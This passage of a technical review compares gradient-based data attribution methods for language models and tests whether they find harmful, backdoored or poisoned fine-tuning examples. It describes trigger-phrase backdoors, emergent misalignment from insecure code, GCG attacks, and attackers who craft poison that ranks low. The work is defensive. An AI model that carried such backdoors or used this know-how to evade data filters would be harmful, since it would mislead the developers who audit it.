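The other test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), checks the scores of all examples. It requires training many models, each on a random subset of the data, such as half. The sum of the influence scores in each subset is used to predict how well that model will do on a test example. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above the gradient dot product, representation similarity and TRAK. The GPT-2 test did not include TRAK, which had no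 public implementation for language modelling.

The large run used Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens from the OpenWebText collection. On one A100 GPU, LoGra scored 79,004 pairs of training and query examples per second when it processed 256 queries at a time. EK-FAC scored only 12.2 pairs per second because it must recompute the training gradients for every batch of queries. LoGra's 6,500-fold speedup depends on large query batches. With 4 queries at a time, it scored 1,600 pairs per second, about 130 times EK-FAC's rate.

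Computing and saving the gradients takes about 59 hours at the reported speed, but only has to be done once. The saved gradients filled 3.5 terabytes. At the same size per example, a fine-tuning set of ten thousand examples would fill about 18 gigabytes.

Unadjusted scores often rank outliers with very large gradients highest, so Choe and colleagues normalised each score by the training example's self-influence. This correction could make bad data harder to find, because mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence.

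Choe and colleagues judged the Llama results only by whether the top matches resembled the model's output. For a response about a dream-manipulation product, LoGra's top match was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. Some top matches did not resemble the output at all, especially with the smaller model Pythia-1.4B. As one explanation, Choe and colleagues suggest that gradients may reflect features people can hardly perceive. If so, a lack of resemblance does not count against LoGra, though resemblance still counts in its favour. They also assumed, without confirming it, that most of OpenWebText was in Llama's training data. The run showed that LoGra is fast enough for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it included no fine-tuning set or planted examples, so it did not test whether LoGra finds bad fine-tuning data.

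### Rank-one storage

Once the gradients are on disk, reading them takes longer than comparing them. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, timed LoGra on 1,000 queries against 233,000 training examples and found that loading gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds.

LoRIF makes the files smaller by storing each compressed gradient, which is a small matrix, as two vectors whose outer product approximates it. For a 64 by 64 matrix, this takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. A single token's gradient has this rank-one form, but an example's gradient is a sum over many tokens, so the approximation loses detail. Storing gradients this way cut the query time to 11 seconds.

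LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, which cut the time to 7 seconds. Its score, like DataInf's, is a dot product minus a correction, but LoRIF shrinks each direction it keeps by the full $c/(c+\lambda)$.

The storage saved allows longer projections, which Li, Le and colleagues found to raise the LDS substantially on GPT-2. With the same storage, a longer projection in rank-one form beat a shorter one stored more faithfully. LoRIF needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGra at comparable quality. LoRIF also ran on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) drops LoRIF's curvature correction and uses the rest of the method to filter fine-tuning data for safety.

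### LoGra on fine-tuned models

In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues tested LoGra in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so that its answers could only come from the fine-tuning documents. The function task teaches made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. A harder version adds distractors, short lines that copy the test question's wording but concern a different function. The routing task teaches rules for sending objects to one of two queues. LoGra compressed each gradient from 129.9 million values, one per LoRA weight, to 126,976, or 256 per adapter matrix.

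If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$. The table gives averages over several values of $N$ up to 50. Random ranking would score at most 0.02 on average. The adjusted scores use the log-odds instead of the loss and count only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document.

| Method | Functions: standard | Functions: adjusted | With distractors: standard | With distractors: adjusted | Routing: standard | Routing: adjusted |
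|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, full gradients | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Dot product, LoGra's compressed gradients | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| LoGra with curvature | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

LoGra fails on the plain function task mostly because it uses the gradient of the loss. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, this gradient is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds. A fine-tuned model gives what it has learned a probability near 1, so the tokens it learned a fact from can contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient. Switching to log-odds, without selecting tokens, raises LoGra's recall on this task from 0.08 to 0.89.

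With the adjusted scores, compression barely lowered the dot product's recall on the function tasks but halved it on the routing task. Adding LoGra's curvature correction then lowered recall on both function tasks and barely raised it on routing. EK-FAC's correction, which works on full gradients, didn't lower recall on any task and raised it considerably on routing. Curvature can therefore be useful for LoRA-tuned models, but LoGra's compressed version added little in this test. Keyword search, which needs no model, had a recall of at least 0.96 on every task because the test questions share distinctive words with the right documents.

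Lengthening the projection from 4,000 numbers to 126,976 raised TRAK's recall on the plain function task from 0.36 to 0.76. The largest training set had only 2,500 documents, so even 4,000 numbers should keep the training directions distinct. The leakage that Hu and colleagues describe may explain the difference in recall, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

Finding the documents that state a fact is also different from finding those the model depends on. In a separate retraining test with real facts, Yu and colleagues removed all 11,522 training examples that stated any of 50 facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by 9 points. Removing the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC with log-odds lowered accuracy by 44 points. The test did not include LoGra.

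In their November 2026 evaluation, Sindlinger and colleagues compressed gradients with a two-sided projection of the same form as LoGra's, but they didn't run LoGra either. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch and compared three methods that handle curvature differently. K-FAC estimates it from full-length activations and output gradients, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients much as LoGra does, and gradient cosine similarity ignores it. K-FAC was best at finding sentences with each of the four grammatical constructions, TrackStar was best for facts, and cosine similarity was consistently the weakest.

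They also varied the order of the steps in a smaller test of K-FAC. When they corrected for curvature before projecting, 56% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction, averaged over the four constructions. Merging the two steps into one more efficient operation gave 54%. For grammar, estimating curvature before compression seems to work better than estimating it afterwards. But K-FAC also samples outputs from the model, whereas TrackStar uses the training text, which could account for part of K-FAC's lead.

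## Do these methods find harmful or poisoned fine-tuning examples?

A developer whose fine-tuned model misbehaves can collect a reference set of bad outputs, or known examples of the same kind of harm, and use influence scores to rank every training example against it. The developer then inspects or simply removes the top-ranked examples, fine-tunes the original model again on the rest, and measures the attack success rate again. Most published tests stop after the ranking and check only whether planted examples reached the top.

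### The first broad test

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with largely negative results. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, then checked whether the top-ranked training example for a harmful response was harmful.

They also planted backdoors, which are training examples that teach a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a phrase such as "sudo mode". A top-ranked example counted as correct only if it contained the same trigger as the test prompt.

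The table gives the percentage of correct top picks on Llama-2-7B. The guessing rates for backdoors assume that the training set also has an equally large class of examples without a trigger.

| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful | 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 72.0 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 42.6 |
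| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 8 | 50 | 25 | 17 |

With 8% harmful data, DataInf did no better than guessing, and the dot product did far worse. Guessing would pick a harmful example about 8% of the time, so the dot product must have ranked harmless examples at the top, probably because it is biased towards long gradients. In one case Li and colleagues show, the dot product and LiSSA both traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. They did not test gradient cosine similarity, which removes the bias towards long gradients, or LoGra, which they cite.

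Representation similarity found fewer of the harmful examples than its top picks suggest. Li and colleagues also took as many of the highest-ranked examples as there were harmful examples in the data, and measured what share of them were harmful. With 8% harmful data, this share was 51% on Llama-2 but only 16% on Mistral, or about 3 of the top 20, so removing those 20 on Mistral would have left most of the harmful data in place.

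The backdoor results make DataInf look worse than it is. Retrieving an example with the wrong trigger counts as an error, even though the example is poisoned and a developer would want to remove it. The responses to different triggers also open with different stock phrases, such as "Sure daddy!" and "Good!", which makes them easy to match by similarity.

### Does damping cancel the curvature correction?

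Li and colleagues noticed that the methods with a curvature correction performed much like the plain dot product. Their explanation, that low rank and damping make the inverse nearly a multiple of the identity, rests on a series from which they drop everything after the second term:

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{H}{\lambda} + \frac{H^2}{\lambda^2} - \cdots\right)$$

The series converges only if the largest curvature is smaller than the damping $\lambda$. Low rank does not guarantee this, and the expansion does not use low rank anywhere. Along a direction with curvature $c$, the exact inverse is $1/(c+\lambda)$ and the proposed substitute is $1/\lambda$, which is too large by a factor of $1 + c/\lambda$. For a curvature of 1, the substitute is 10% too large when $\lambda = 10$, but 101 times the exact value when $\lambda = 0.01$. The argument therefore holds only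 when damping is large relative to the curvature.

The similar test results don't fill this gap. DataInf undercorrects regardless of what the exact inverse looks like, and LiSSA's ten iterations may have been too few to correct much. EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not test, clearly improved on the dot product for a LoRA-tuned model in Yu and colleagues' routing task.

Li and colleagues also argue that changes in a model's weights don't reliably reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data each moved Llama-2's weights by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. The equal distances are weak evidence, because an influence score also depends on the direction of the change. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about the distance expected if their weights had moved in perpendicular directions. Stronger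 evidence is that the models trained on harmful and on mixed data were 0.16 apart, even though their attack success rates were almost the same.

### When the training data contain refusals

Developers often add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data to make a model safer. The DATE-LM benchmark of Jiao and colleagues tests whether a method can distinguish these from unsafe examples. Its basic version mixes unsafe examples into ordinary conversations, and a second version adds 66 to 121 refusals. The unsafe examples come from ToxicChat (conversations with real users), XSTest-Response and JailbreakBench. The table gives the average AUPRC over these three sources. A random ranking would score below 0.01.

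| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: no refusals | Llama-3.2-1B: refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: no refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |

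DataInf is again almost the same as the dot product. Scaling gradients to length one helped much more than DataInf's or EK-FAC's curvature correction, which fits the explanation that long gradients caused the failures in the earlier test.

Adding refusals lowered every score in the table. The scores of safety classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text, fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.817 for Wildguard and from 0.782 to 0.766 for Llama-Guard. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods respond to similar style even when the intent differs. This is a serious error for an influence score, because training on a refusal should make a harmful answer less likely, so the refusal belongs near the bottom of the ranking.

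Scores differ widely between sources, which the averages don't show. Without refusals, DataInf on the 1B Llama model ranked the JailbreakBench examples perfectly but scored 0.215 on ToxicChat. Classifiers also did poorly on ToxicChat. Wildguard scored 0.560 there, compared with 0.989 for representation similarity on the 8B model. Wildguard's high average is partly due to XSTest-Response, which its own developers released.

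Jiao and colleagues left DataInf out at 8B because it did not scale to that size in their setup. Kwon and colleagues had run it on a 13B model, but with only 900 training examples per dataset, and Jiao and colleagues describe those datasets as extremely small and the task as trivial. The compute DataInf needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples and weights, so the obstacle was probably a lack of available compute. On the 1B models, DataInf took two to eight times as long as the dot product, which needed 8 GPU-hours at 8B. At the same ratios, DataInf would need 16 to 64 GPU-hours at 8B, if its gradients fit in memory.

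### Choosing the reference examples

A misbehaving model's own harmful output can make a poor reference set, even though it is the obvious choice. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, attribute this to the harmless words in a long response. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and most tokens in a harmful response are ordinary language.

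Suppose 10 of a response's 200 tokens are unsafe, and their gradients all have length 3 and point in the same direction. The other 190 tokens have gradients of length 1 in a perpendicular, neutral direction. The summed gradient has a component of 30 in the unsafe direction and 190 in the neutral one, so its cosine similarity to a purely unsafe gradient is 0.16. Harmless training examples whose gradients point in the neutral direction would score far higher.

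The first version of their method, called DABUF, worked around this with a small set of verified examples. Llama-Guard screened more than 40,000 training examples and flagged fewer than 200. People checked these and kept the ones that were unsafe. DABUF then used LESS-style compressed gradients to rank the whole training set by similarity to the verified examples. The ranking can find unsafe examples that Llama-Guard missed, but it still depends on Llama-Guard to supply the initial examples.

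Each training set included more than 120 refusals, and about 0.2% of the examples were unsafe, based on the paper's counts (its text gives the share as below 0.025%). DABUF improved on the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% in AUPRC for jailbreak data and 44.1% for gender bias. The paper's latest version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, renames the method Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA). DRA reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both training and reference examples, and works with hidden activations as well as gradients.

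Jiao and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference set affects results on Pythia-1B. With held-out unsafe examples as the reference set, LESS had an AUPRC of 0.724 on XSTest-Response and 1.000 on JailbreakBench. With the model's own unsafe responses, its AUPRC fell to 0.006 and 0.002, no better than a random ranking. The other gradient methods' scores fell by about as much.

Neutral tokens can't explain all of this, because the held-out examples contain them too. The held-out examples also come from the same sources as the planted ones, so they have the same format. A developer facing an unknown problem would not have that advantage.

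A short calculation, which neither paper makes, suggests another reason. If a model samples many responses to a prompt, their average loss gradient is zero:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

Averaging the gradients of only the unsafe responses gives the gradient of the log-probability of an unsafe answer. This is the right target, but it shrinks as unsafe answers become nearly certain. With a few dozen responses, the random variation between them can easily be larger than this gradient.

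### What happens after removal and retraining

For each of four filters, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again. They tested three models on three data sources, without refusals in the training data. LESS gave the lowest attack success rate in all nine cases. On Llama-3.1-8B with ToxicChat, the rate fell from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS, 27.3% with Wildguard and 29.3% with representation similarity.

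This order is surprising because representation similarity had ranked those unsafe examples almost perfectly, scoring 0.989, while LESS scored 0.499. LESS may have found examples that had more effect on the model's behaviour, including some that nobody had labelled unsafe. But a model trained without the planted examples had a rate of 32.0%, higher than after any of the three filters, which suggests that chance has a large effect on these rates. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 30 prompts for two of the sources and 10 for XSTest-Response, each run five times. LESS's nine wins are hard to attribute to chance alone, but the size of any single improvement is uncertain. With Pythia-1B and JailbreakBench, the rate was higher after filtering with LESS (42.0%) than without filtering (38.7%).

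Pan and colleagues also report that models were safer after the data DABUF flagged was removed. They tested on 30 ToxicChat prompts and 20 XSTest-Response prompts, so one changed answer moves the rate by 3.3 percentage points on ToxicChat and 5 on XSTest-Response.

The largest removal test also had the most encouraging results. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Most of the data in it that weaken safety look harmless. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, has no curvature term and computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, so backpropagation can stop early. In a preliminary test on math problems, using only these blocks was about 92% faster than using all of them. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on 8 H100 GPUs.

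They scored the examples against 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset, removed the highest-scoring 20%, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned three small models on it and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to each harmful request. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
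|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38 | 48 |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39 | 46 |
| SafeTulu | 37 | 30 | 41 |

The judge, which rated the safety of each example's content, barely helped. SafeTulu also did better than random removal and an earlier gradient filter by He, Xia and Henderson, which scores each example by its similarity to harmful responses minus its similarity to safe ones. Scores on tests of general ability, coding, math and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on unfiltered data. But Reddy and colleagues did not compare SimpleLoRIF with representation similarity, the strongest simple method in the tests by Li and colleagues and in DATE-LM, so it is unclear whether the gradients were necessary.

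All the gradients came from a fourth model, Qwen 3 0.6B, so the filter identifies data that tend to weaken safety in several models. It does not show what made a particular model unsafe. The removed examples included many failed code executions and arithmetic problems told as stories. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and do not claim that they cause the loss of safety.

They also tested SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model harmful in unrelated ways. They took models fine-tuned to write insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples against those answers. The AUC for separating insecure from secure examples was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. A model's own outputs can therefore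 work as a reference set, although the Qwen result is too close to chance (0.5) for a reliable filter.

Gradient methods did worse in other removal experiments. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that no attribution method beat random removal on most of the behaviours tested. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Training on narrow parts of the data could reproduce most of the general assistant behaviours, which would explain why removing a selected part changes so little. When the researchers mixed data that cause emergent misalignment into harmless data, a language-model judge was best at finding the harmful data, followed by a probe (a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations).

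A probe also worked well in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which studied harmful compliance that emerged when OLMo 2 7B learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Retraining without the data that the probe flagged cut this behaviour by 63%, more than gradient-based or judge-based filtering did. *Concept Influence*, which combines influence estimation with interpretability tools, gave the best results on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Approximations that need less compute matched ordinary influence functions in many of the paper's settings.

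### Newer methods for tracing poison

After their negative result, Li and colleagues presented RepT at ICLR 2026. It compares examples using the model's activations and the gradients with respect to those activations, instead of the much longer weight gradients. The activations capture what an example is about, and their gradients link the example to the output being investigated. Li and colleagues tested RepT on harmful content, backdoors and false knowledge from contaminated training data.

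Reddy and colleagues say that GradSentry (2026) targets backdoors in which an explicit trigger produces a fixed response. They consider insecure code a different problem because it has no explicit trigger or fixed response.

Jiawei Li's 2025 poison detector needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It computes influence scores before and after inverting the sentiment of the text. A normal example's influence should change with the meaning, so the detector flags examples whose influence is strong both times.

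An attacker who knows how a developer computes influence scores can also manipulate them, for example by designing poisoned examples that rank low.
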